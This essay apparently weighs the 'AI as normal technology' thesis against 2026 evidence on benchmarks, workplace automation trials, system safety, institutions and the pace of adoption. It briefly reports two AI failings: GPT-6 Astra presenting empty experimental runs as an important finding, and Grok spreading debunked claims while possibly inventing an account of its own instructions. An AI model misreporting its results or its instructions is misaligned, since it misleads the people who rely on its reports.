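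This makes the view much harder to refute with news of a better model, which critics may find too convenient. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that abilities are a precondition. They planned to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for testing AI agents, into an early warning system for when agents become able to transform a particular field. If little changes after agents pass such a threshold, that supports their claim about other barriers, while a change in the field within a year or two would count strongly against it.

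### What AI could do by the end of 2026

The claim that AI's abilities are exaggerated has become harder to defend over the past year, but the best AI models still scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, according to the foundation's paper. The test consists of unfamiliar puzzle games, all of which people can solve. Players aren't told the rules or the aim, so they have to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning and plan how to win.

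In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at simple two-dimensional games, even though it had settled the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that mathematicians had been working on since the 1970s. Much of the trouble came from the test's setup, which discarded the model's earlier reasoning as it played. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condense long histories.

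ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* therefore reported two scores for the next model in September. One was for ARC Prize's standard setup, in which a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and the other was for an adapted setup like OpenAI's. GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) covered the first perfect score, in November. The model's result on the standard setup comes from ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month.

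| | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Best models at launch, March 2026 | under 1% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

The perfect score needs its qualification, as Faisal (2026) also stresses in *ARC Prize 2026*. But the adapted setup lets the model remember its own thinking, as a human player does, without explaining the games to it. The higher score is probably the better guide to what the model can do in practice, and the lower score shows that a test can understate an ability as well as exaggerate it. Smaller teams also made rapid progress. In the competition for ARC-AGI-2, the previous test in the series, the winning score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026, with programs that anyone can download and run offline.

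Other results in mathematics followed the cycle double cover conjecture. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In November, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the most famous open question about prime numbers.

These results refute some sceptical arguments outright. Narayanan and Kapoor explained GPT-4's bar exam score by saying that language models are good at recalling what they have memorised, but recall can't explain a proof that didn't exist before. Mitchell wrote in 2021 that deep learning systems often cannot learn the abstract ideas they would need in new situations. ARC-AGI-3 tests that ability directly, at least in simple games, and the best models now have it. The same models also prove theorems and write software, so it is now harder to argue that progress on one task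 brings AI no closer to general ability.

The history of failed forecasts is also weaker evidence than it used to be. Mitchell's list of optimistic statements includes a 2008 prediction by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, that AI would pass the human level in the mid-2020s. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, considered whether Anthropic's newest model had reached artificial general intelligence, defined as being "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people do on a computer. He answered "almost". This definition leaves out physical work and most of what people do with one another, so Legg wasn't simply right. But anyone who assumed in 2021 that every such forecast would fail by a wide margin would have been badly wrong.

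Other parts of Mitchell's argument have survived. She listed complex mathematical problems among the things that are relatively easy for machines, so the new proofs fit her account of the second fallacy. Success in mathematics without a body counts against the strongest form of her argument about the fourth, but provides little evidence about whether a machine could look after a child. Her warning about names also applies to a test with "AGI" in its title. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model's result impressive but no proof of general intelligence, whatever the name of the test. He expected the model to perform best where a computer can check the answer and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

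### The gap that remains on real work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested something close to Marcus's prediction by trying to automate its own jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described the first large round in October, in which six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff judged the results by the standard they apply to one another's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

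GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and gave them so little room to answer that 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then mistakenly presented these blanks as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to copy. The models generally did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgement.

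Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra, which had just scored perfectly on ARC-AGI-3, averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher. The two were roughly level on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks, so the index did not capture something that matters at work. The models tended to stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

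This is good evidence that high scores still exaggerate AI's usefulness, but it comes from one small organisation that has demanding standards and does unusual work. The test's design is also biased against AI. Epoch had dropped the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. If Epoch removes each task once a model masters it, the remaining tasks will always make AI look unready, even as it takes over more of the work.

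The results support the first claim more than the second. Epoch's staff kept doing the work themselves because the models weren't good enough, not because of habit, law or the cost of reorganising, and a better model could change that. Hong and colleagues expect people to hand over more tasks as AI reaches the human standard on them, with much larger economic effects. This had already happened with the basic chart, which Epoch now partly automates in its daily work. Epoch could make that change without asking a regulator or retraining anyone, and a bad chart harms nobody, whereas a hospital that wanted AI to read its scans would have much more to arrange.

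## Where does the essay's confidence in institutions come from?

A hospital that wants AI to read its scans has to satisfy regulators, insurers and its own doctors, and may have to answer to a court if something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such arrangements to keep AI under control across the economy. They wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that staying in control "does not require drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs".

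Some of that confidence comes from business history. Narayanan and Kapoor list American industries whose companies once competed by neglecting safety, including steamboats, mining, meatpacking and garment-making. Customers and workers could not easily judge the danger, so careless companies faced no consequences until regulation imposed them. They see self-driving cars as a more recent example of safety helping a company succeed. Waymo, which was cautious, did better than Cruise, which lost its licence, and Uber, which had to sell its self-driving unit. Most of the scholars they cite on how societies handle technology are less reassuring.

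### Who gains from a new machine?

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and determines its social effects. Narayanan and Kapoor reject it, especially the idea of AI as an agent that shapes its own future. In *Power and Progress*, which the essay cites, the economists Acemoglu and Johnson attack a related assumption they call the "productivity bandwagon", the belief that wages will rise when machines make an economy more productive.

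They think this happens only if the machines make employers want more workers, for instance by creating new tasks, and workers have enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains. Suppose ten weavers produce £100 of cloth a week and earn £60 between them, and new looms raise their output to £150. The owner will have to pay them more if other mills are competing to hire weavers, but can go on paying £60 and keep the extra £50 if unemployed weavers are ready to replace them.

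British textile workers spent a long time in the second situation. From the late eighteenth century, machines ruined many skilled hand weavers, and the new factories employed women and children for long hours at low pay. Real wages barely rose for most of the century after 1750, although economic historians still argue about the exact timing. Conditions improved later in the nineteenth century. Railways and other new industries needed skilled people, Parliament limited working hours, trade unions gained legal protection and more men got the vote. In Acemoglu and Johnson's account, people had to organise and fight for these reforms, which the machines did not bring about by themselves.

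The history of industrial pay is good evidence against determinism, because pay stagnated at first and rose later, as power shifted. It is much weaker evidence that AI will go well, because if the outcome depends on who has power, a society can steer a technology badly for generations. Acemoglu and Johnson wrote *Power and Progress* partly because they thought technology companies were already steering AI badly, by using it mainly to replace and monitor workers.

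### Safety belongs to the whole system

Narayanan and Kapoor look for ways to keep AI under control in system safety, a branch of engineering that studies accidents in complex systems such as aircraft. Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies seven lessons from the engineer Nancy Leveson to AI. One is that a system made of reliable parts can still be unsafe. Software can meet its specification exactly and still cause an accident if the specification's writers misunderstood the situation.

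In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. American investigators found that the car could not recognise a truck crossing its path, and that its design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods and use Autopilot in ways the manufacturer had warned against. Better vision software would fix only the first problem. Tesla could also have restricted where Autopilot worked, or made sure that drivers were watching the road. A system therefore needs safeguards around its components as well as in them.

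Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to fraud. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or phishing, so they would rely mostly on email filters, secure browsers and staff training. They cite Dobbe alongside a list of engineering methods that includes back-up components and switches that stop a system when it passes a safety limit.

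According to Dobbe, anyone who controls a process needs a goal that includes safety, a way to act, a way to observe the process, and a working model of it. Such a model is difficult to form for AI. In *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (Prospect, 2025), Ethan Zuckerman objected that the word "normal" suggests machines that behave in ways we understand. For about a day in May 2025, the chatbot Grok answered unrelated questions with debunked claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. An engineer had probably made a mistake in its hidden instructions, but the evidence for this came partly from Grok's own description of those instructions, which it might have made up.

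Narayanan and Kapoor make less use of another of Leveson's lessons, that systems tend to drift towards higher risk, especially when managers are under pressure to cut costs. They expect market forces to reduce risk instead, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. That seems right for frequent, visible errors, which cost a company money immediately, but less so for rare disasters, because a company that skips the precautions saves money until one happens.

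Two of the essay's encouraging examples look worse in Dobbe's chapter. In both cases, institutions punished carelessness more effectively than they prevented it. Uber left the self-driving business after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been looking at a phone, and investigators also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, supervision and safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor praise aviation for holding AI to its existing safety standards, but Dobbe describes how Boeing, under pressure from competitors, bypassed checks on how new engines would affect the 737 MAX's automatic controls, and two of the planes crashed.

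### Why prepare for harm instead of preventing it?

Marchant and Stevens (2017), in *Resilience*, sort the ways to govern a new technology by whether they apply before or after harm occurs and whether they tend to permit or restrict the technology. They give an example of what each approach suits best.

| | Permissive | Prohibitive |
|---|---|---|
| **Before harm** | Risk analysis: a new chemical | Precaution: genetic modification of a flu virus |
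| **After harm** | Resilience: artificial intelligence | Liability: a self-driving car accident |

Regulators who use risk analysis estimate the danger from scientific data and reduce it to an acceptable level. This works fairly well for chemicals, which laboratories can test, but estimates of the risk from dioxins and similar chemicals have differed 1,600-fold depending on the assumptions used. Precaution means restricting a technology until somebody shows that it is safe. Its main weakness is that people lose the technology's benefits in the meantime, some of which may save lives.

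Liability avoids guesswork because courts deal with harm that has already happened, but victims have to prove who caused it. Marchant and Stevens imagine someone whose lungs are damaged by carbon nanotubes, microscopic tubes that many manufacturers use. The victim would have to find out whose nanotubes caused the damage, perhaps decades later, when the company might no longer exist.

A government that relies on resilience lets people use the technology, watches for early signs of harm and prepares to limit the damage. It might monitor products after they go on sale, pass laws that expire unless legislators renew them, or require back-up systems and "kill switches". Marchant and Stevens borrow the reasoning from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who thought people discover what is safe by trial and error. Resilience is attractive when nobody can list the risks in advance, because a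 government can prepare to recover from a shock without knowing exactly what it will be.

Marchant and Stevens accept that trial and error works only if people survive the errors, and say that the case for precaution is much stronger when the likely harm is serious and irreversible. In 2017 they assigned AI to resilience because they judged the risks of superintelligence to be "diffuse and distant". Someone who thinks the danger is close could accept their whole framework and group AI with the flu virus as a case for precaution. Their article therefore isn't independent support for applying resilience to AI, because its recommendation depends on the view of catastrophic risk that Narayanan and Kapoor are defending. Marchant and Stevens also wanted governments to combine all four approaches. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the approaches can complement each other, but they are more firmly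 opposed to restricting AI in advance.

### Perrow's "normal" accidents

Marchant and Stevens briefly cite *Normal Accidents*, a 1984 book by the sociologist Charles Perrow, for the point that more complex technologies bring more unexpected accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor do not mention Perrow in their essay, although its title also uses the word "normal". Perrow called an accident "normal" if it follows from how a system is built, however rarely it happens.

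Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. Workers had also left valves in the back-up water supply shut. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back its emergency cooling, which made things worse. Each fault was manageable on its own, but nobody understood their combined effect in time.

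Perrow thought such accidents were inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack. A nuclear power station has both properties, whereas a university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in the timetable rarely spreads far.

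Adding safeguards may not help much. A system with 10 parts has 45 possible pairs of parts, and a system with 100 has 4,950. Adding one safety device to the larger system creates another 100 pairs. Most will never matter, but engineers cannot test every combination, and the device may cause an accident. Perrow also thought that complex systems need people on the spot who can improvise, while tightly coupled systems need strict central control, and that no organisation can do both well. He concluded that some technologies need better safeguards, that others need tighter limits, and that people should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

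Narayanan and Kapoor come close to the opposite conclusion about nuclear power. They give reactor control as an example of something people do well, by automating the parts that need great speed and keeping charge of the rest. But some of their proposals would reduce coupling. They approve of the "circuit breakers" that regulators introduced after automated trading helped cause a sudden stock market crash in 2010, which force a pause in trading. They also prefer many separate AI systems to a few that everyone depends on. They do not discuss whether some uses of AI would remain too dangerous however many safeguards people added.

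Perrow's theory has critics too, because it gives no clear idea of how often accidents should happen, and other researchers have studied organisations, such as the crews of aircraft carriers, that run dangerous systems for years with few disasters. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers can learn from past disasters, cites "Moving beyond normal accidents and high reliability organizations", in which Leveson and three colleagues responded to both sides. In system safety, complexity and coupling are partly matters of design, so engineers can often reduce them, and the same is true of AI. There is plenty of time to catch a mistake when a clerk reads a chatbot's draft letter the next day, but there may be none when several AI agents act on one another's output within seconds.

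### AI as a social technology

A month before the essay came out, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) also rejected the picture of AI as a new kind of being. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*, compared large models to markets, bureaucracies and elections. All of these turn a mass of information into something people can use. A price, for example, summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know, so nobody has to understand the whole economy, but it leaves out things such as pollution. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter draws on letters that thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

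Farrell, a political scientist, attended the Knight Institute workshop on AI and democratic freedoms, where Narayanan and Kapoor received comments on their essay. Both groups also cite *Power and Progress*. This shows contact and shared reading, but not that either group took the argument from the other.

Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi developed the idea further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, published in May 2026. They stress that a useful summary can favour one group over another. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into grades so that buyers did not have to inspect it. The owners of grain elevators then mixed good grain with bad until the mixture just qualified for a higher grade, and profited at the farmers' expense. The farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain what was wrong with such a technical system. Farrell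 and Shalizi expect people to have the same trouble explaining how AI has harmed them.

The two views differ most on what institutions do. Narayanan and Kapoor usually compare AI to electricity, and an inspector can check whether a factory's wiring is safe without using electricity to decide. Farrell and colleagues think the effects of large models will be "markedly different" from those of steam or electricity. If officials use AI to summarise complaints and draft rules, AI changes the institution that is supposed to oversee it. Farrell and Shalizi worry, for instance, that AI summaries of public comments will capture common complaints but miss the rare, surprising one that officials most need to hear. Maoist China is an earlier case of officials relying on misleading summaries. Provincial statistics exaggerated the harvest, the central authorities took too much grain, and more than 30 million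 people starved.

Farrell also explained the slow adoption of important technologies differently from Narayanan and Kapoor. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, based on a talk to Italian political scientists, he attributed it to the social changes these technologies require and to political struggles over who will benefit. He thought Narayanan and Kapoor had few specific arguments about what AI's social effects would be.

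The social technology argument's description of large models has dated. Its supporters call them statistical summaries of what people have already written and say they perform worst on anything new, which is hard to reconcile with models that prove theorems nobody had proved before. The argument about institutions doesn't depend on this description, though, because a more capable model would change government offices even more.

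### How well have institutions coped?

Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence depends partly on their forecast that AI will spread slowly, which would give legislators and courts time to adapt. But institutions also need pressure to act. British institutions had decades to respond to the harm factories caused, but for much of that time Parliament had little reason to hurry, because most of the people who were suffering could not vote and had little power to organise.

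Some of the essay's own examples are discouraging. Narayanan and Kapoor note that in the early decades of the car, people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility. The United States passed its first comprehensive federal vehicle safety law in 1966, about seventy years after Americans began buying cars. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that market forces did not make social media companies serve the public well, and that regulators were slow to act. They explain that a car crash is easy to trace to a faulty product, whereas researchers still disagree about what social media has done to people. They expect some uses of AI to be like transport and others to be like social media. Their confidence is therefore best justified where harm is quick, visible and easy to trace. It is harder to justify for hiring software, because an applicant who is wrongly rejected may never know that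 anything went wrong.

Paul Ohm, a legal scholar who reviewed Narayanan and Kapoor's work for Jotwell in June 2026, was sympathetic but thought they relied too much on resilience and paid too little attention to the companies and investors who already have too much power. He also pointed out that in *AI Snake Oil* they called the institutions that buy worthless predictive software "broken". Some of those same institutions, which include courts, employers and universities, will have to use more powerful AI responsibly. Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent the concentration of power, but Ohm found the remedies in their later essays mild.

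Institutions can also weaken while AI is spreading. Farrell and Shalizi describe a conversation with someone close to DOGE, the Trump administration's project to cut the federal government. This person expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in 2026 and most expert staff to lose their jobs anyway, and so was not worried about dismissing them. This is only an anecdote, and Farrell and Shalizi say that the cuts had many causes, but it suggests that exaggerated expectations of AI can damage the agencies that are supposed to control it.

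Most of the capable regulators in the essay are American or European. Other governments have a motive to regulate AI well, since they would suffer the accidents themselves, but they still need inspectors, independent courts and technical staff. Resilience also requires money for monitoring and back-up systems. Comin and Hobijn found that new technologies now reach poor countries sooner than they used to, so a poor country may have AI in its banks and police stations long before anyone there can oversee it.

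Rich countries with good institutions can also fail. Dobbe describes how Dutch authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of algorithms that discriminated by ethnicity and income. Many families fell into debt and had to sell their homes. The Dutch data protection agency eventually investigated, and in 2020 a court in The Hague struck down SyRI, a government fraud-detection system. In a country with no independent court or data protection agency, the families might have had nowhere to complain.

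## Has AI spread at the pace these traditions would predict?

Institutions will have time to adapt only if AI spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Much of their evidence for slow adoption comes from a survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, which the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming began in August 2024. That month, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, 39.4% of adults used generative AI at home or at work. About 32% had used it in the past week, but only 10.6% had used it every day.

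In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor round the first figure to 40%, but add that AI assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours because most people used it infrequently. They put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people get about 25% more done in an hour with AI (0.5% × 0.25 = 0.125%).

But Bick and colleagues had also pointed out that generative AI reached 40% of adults within two years of its first mass-market product, while the personal computer (PC) reached only 20% within three years. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that PCs cost much more than chatbots, and that the comparison ignores how many hours people spend on each. They thought generative AI might well have spread much more slowly than the PC if measured by hours of use.

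The objection about price is weaker, since a low price helps explain fast adoption but doesn't disprove it. The objection about hours is fair, and a later version of the research adds to it. Bick and colleagues found that people adopted generative AI faster than PCs or the internet overall, but only about as fast as PCs at work. AI's lead over the PC therefore comes from use outside work, where it affects productivity less.

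### How many people, and for how long?

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in "DevDay 2026 Recap" (September 2026). This figure includes everyone who uses its products in a given week, whether they ask ChatGPT for one recipe or work with it all day. The internet reached a billion users in about 2005, roughly fourteen years after the web opened to the public. But most of those people first needed to get a computer and a connection, which ChatGPT's users already had.

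The American survey provides a better idea of depth. The table combines figures from Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) and the St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

| | Late 2024 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 45% | 62% |
| Workers who use it for their job | 33% | 45% |
| Workers who used it for their job last week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
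| Work hours in which people used it | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours it saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

The current series starts at 45% of adults in August 2024, compared with 39.4% in the essay, so it is safer to compare the two columns with each other than with the essay's figures. Use has clearly grown on every measure, but nearly four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Americans still did about 94% of their work without generative AI.

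The estimate of hours is rough. Bick, Blandin and Deming explain in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* that people choose from broad answers such as "1 to 4 hours per day". Someone who gives that answer for all five days of a 40-hour week could have used AI for between 5 and 20 hours, and the researchers use the midpoint, 12.5. They also count only the time people spend actively using AI. An agent that works alone all afternoon while its user sits in meetings adds almost nothing to the total, so the figure has probably become too low as agents have improved.

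Equitable Growth describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". The researchers asked nearly 14,000 workers which of their occupation's main tasks they did, and which of those they regularly used AI for. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But fewer than 3% of tasks had a majority of workers using AI for them, and no task had more than 70%. Even in occupations where nearly everyone uses AI, people use it for different parts of the job.

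Diffusion researchers would recognise one of the explanations. People who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks than newer users did, and age, education and sex explained little of the difference between workers. People seem to have to learn what AI is good for, and what they learn in one task seems to carry over to the next. If so, they will keep finding more uses for it for some years, even if the models stop improving.

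Managers are not using AI much more than their staff. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two thirds regularly used AI, but executives averaged only 1.5 hours a week. Use also varies widely between firms. In the top tenth of OpenAI's business customers, AI produces 8.3 times as much text per user as in a typical one, and the gap is widening, according to the company's *From assistance to execution* (2026).

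### How many firms?

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). Growth seemed to have stalled by then. The Economist's *Investors bet on AI boom* estimated that the share weighted by employment had slipped to 11%, and found demand "surprisingly flimsy".

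Until November 2025, the Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which leaves out much office work. It then began asking about AI used in any business function. The share of firms reporting such use rose from 17.3% that month to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The stall was either sampling noise or short-lived, and the change of question makes it hard to tell which.

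The wording changed again in October, when an executive order led the Bureau to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Willison (2026) wondered whether this would confuse people in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, but the next two results, 24.2% and 25.0%, show no obvious break. Willison's averages by firm size put AI use at about 41% among firms with at least 250 employees and 21–24% among those with fewer than 50.

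European figures are higher. The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025) puts the share of EU firms with ten or more employees that use AI at 8.1% in 2023, 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. In Germany the share rose from 26% to 37% in the year to 2026, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports a rise of 17 points to 55%. Denmark went from 15% in 2023 to 59% in 2026, according to B.T.'s *Danske virksomheder bruger i stigende grad kunstig intelligens* (2026). But in Bulgaria the share was still below 9% in 2025.

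Surveys of firms find more AI use in Europe, but surveys of workers find more in the United States. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes this contradiction to the survey questions, since European surveys had long asked about uses, such as marketing, that American surveys left out.

We can compare these changes with the spread of older technologies using the slope *b* of Griliches's logistic curve, which is higher for technologies that spread faster. If everyone eventually adopts the technology, *b* is the yearly change in ln(share ÷ (1 − share)).

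| | Share using it | Years | Slope *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid seed on Iowa's corn land, 1933–43 | 0.7% to 99.5% | 10 | 1.0 |
| AI in Danish firms, 2023–26 | 15% to 59% | 3 | 0.7 |
| AI in German firms, 2025–26 | 26% to 37% | 1 | 0.5 |
| AI in American firms, November 2025 to October 2026 | 17.3% to 24.6% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Electricity in North Carolina cotton mills, 1905–26 | 5% to 83% | 21 | 0.2 |

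By this measure, firms are taking up AI two or three times as fast as cotton mills took up electricity, but more slowly than Iowa farmers took up hybrid corn. The slopes are approximate, since each comes from only two figures and nobody knows whether every firm will adopt AI. They also measure only first use, which is the easy part. A firm can count as an AI user because one employee drafted an advertisement with a chatbot. A mill counted as electrified if it had added a few motors to its steam engine, and such mills gained almost nothing. Early diffusion therefore seems faster for AI than it was for electricity, but these figures don't show whether later diffusion will be faster too.

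### Revenue and productivity

Revenue shows what customers will pay for AI, so it leaves out people who use only free versions and gives more weight to heavy users. Fortune's "OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating..." (December 2026) put OpenAI's annualised revenue (monthly revenue times twelve) at about $50 billion at the end of November. Google's annual revenue first reached that level in 2012, fourteen years after its founding. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached it eleven years after the company's founding and four years after ChatGPT's release.

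That is very fast growth for a company, but it is only about 0.05% of world output, and OpenAI's figure had hardly changed in two months. OpenAI also had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to The Next Web ("OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen", November 2026). Part of that loss comes from developing new models, but if OpenAI had to raise its prices, some customers would presumably decide that AI was no longer worth the price.

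Productivity matters most for the essay's argument, but the evidence on it is the thinnest. According to the survey of workers, AI saved 1.6% of work hours in late 2024 and 2.2% in spring 2026. If workers had turned all the additional time saved between those dates into output, it would have added less than half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, and some of them surely spent the time on something else. National productivity figures vary by more than that from year to year for other reasons, so an effect of this size is easy to miss.

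*Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that productivity grew faster in industries that use more AI, by similar amounts in Europe and the United States, but did not establish that AI was the cause. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) found a similar association for 2021–25, strongest for image recognition and the automation of business processes, which firms were using before chatbots became popular. Yotzov and colleagues found that more productive firms are also more likely to adopt AI in the first place, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

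Nine in ten executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three. In the Census Bureau's winter 2025–26 survey, 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed how many people they employed, and Tabarrok notes that the rest split about evenly between increases and cuts.

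None of this distinguishes AI from earlier technologies yet. IBM released its PC in 1981, but American productivity growth picked up only in the mid-1990s. Factory owners began using electric motors in 1883, but the large productivity surge came in the 1920s. Four years after either date, an economist would have found no gain in the national statistics, and early investment in training and reorganisation can even lower measured productivity for a while. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict the lack of a clear surge so far, but so would almost anyone who expected it to take ten years instead of forty.

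### Software

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's impact on real software engineering was hard to measure but appeared "to be modest". That judgement was soon out of date. Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026 (Infobae, "Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...", October 2026). Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line.

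This is much more than first use. A firm has handed most of a central task to AI and changed what its skilled employees do all day, which is the kind of reorganisation that took factories decades. The 45-fold figure needs some caution, because code is closer to an input than an output. A program twice as long may do no more, and somebody has to maintain it. Code contributions can't establish that Anthropic's engineers are 45 times as productive, which would mean that one of them could do in a week what used to take most of a year.

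Anthropic is also about as favourable a case as one could find. Its staff understand the technology unusually well and can ask colleagues to fix whatever doesn't work. Because the company both makes and uses the technology, it also keeps more of the benefit. The rest of the profession is some way behind. Bick and colleagues estimate that people in computer and mathematical occupations used generative AI in 9.2% of their work hours in late 2024 and 15.1% in spring 2026. The figure rose and then fell back to 9.7% at the end of 2025, so most of the increase came in the last six months of that period. The survey has fewer respondents in any single group of occupations, so some of this movement may be noise. It would also miss much of the work that agents do unattended.

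Several features of software development would let AI spread quickly there. Programmers can run a program to see whether it works, and can undo most mistakes before a customer sees them. They rarely need permission to change how they work, and everything they produce is already text on a computer. Diffusion theory would predict fast adoption on nearly all of these grounds, because AI programming tools are easy to try, their results are easy to see and their advantage is large.

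The software case counts against the specific claim that organisations and habits slow AI's spread even outside safety-critical work, since they didn't at Anthropic, but it doesn't refute diffusion theory. It is unclear how many other occupations resemble programming. Some accounting, translation and data analysis work probably does, but a receptionist's job does not, and only 7.6% of American receptionists and information clerks used AI at work, according to Equitable Growth.

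### Where mistakes are serious

The essay predicts that AI will spread slowly wherever errors have serious consequences. In early October 2026, 27.6% of American health care and social assistance businesses used AI, slightly more than the national average, but such figures include low-risk uses. Discussing similar statistics in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that most work in a high-risk field is mundane, and that a doctor who uses AI to transcribe dictated notes counts as a user. In 2024, about 12% of doctors told the American Medical Association that they used chatbots for a more serious purpose, getting a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

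The newer survey of tasks mostly supports these traditions. By one estimate of how much AI could help in each occupation, 61% of medical secretaries should be using it, but only 16.8% do. Workers also use AI much less than expected to prescribe treatments and to check documents for accuracy and compliance. Equitable Growth suggests that privacy rules and the consequences of errors are holding them back. This is better evidence than Narayanan and Kapoor's list of old statistical models, because here AI seems able to help and many workers still don't use it. But it depends on the estimates of what AI could do being roughly right.

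A pilot in Utah shows how a regulator can allow AI into such work in stages. "Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions" (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes how software from Nolla Health began prescribing acne treatments on 5 October without a doctor's visit. The software can choose only from a short list of creams and other topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah had already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines.

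Both sides can cite this example. The pilot is small, cautious and reversible, much like the way Narayanan and Kapoor describe self-driving cars slowly gaining permission to operate more widely. But an AI is now issuing new prescriptions less than four years after ChatGPT appeared, and the state needed only 500 patients to move to the lightest level of checking. If other states copied the scheme and added more serious conditions every few months, AI could spread much faster in high-stakes uses without anyone abandoning caution.

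Driverless taxis may already have reached that stage. After more than two decades of development, Waymo's service grew quickly, from 100,000 paid rides a week in August 2024 to more than 250,000 by the following spring. That is still a tiny share of urban travel, and the company has to gain acceptance in each city and build a fleet there. But a small share is also typical of the early part of an S-curve. The essay's main example of slow development does not show that a safety-critical technology will keep spreading slowly once it works.

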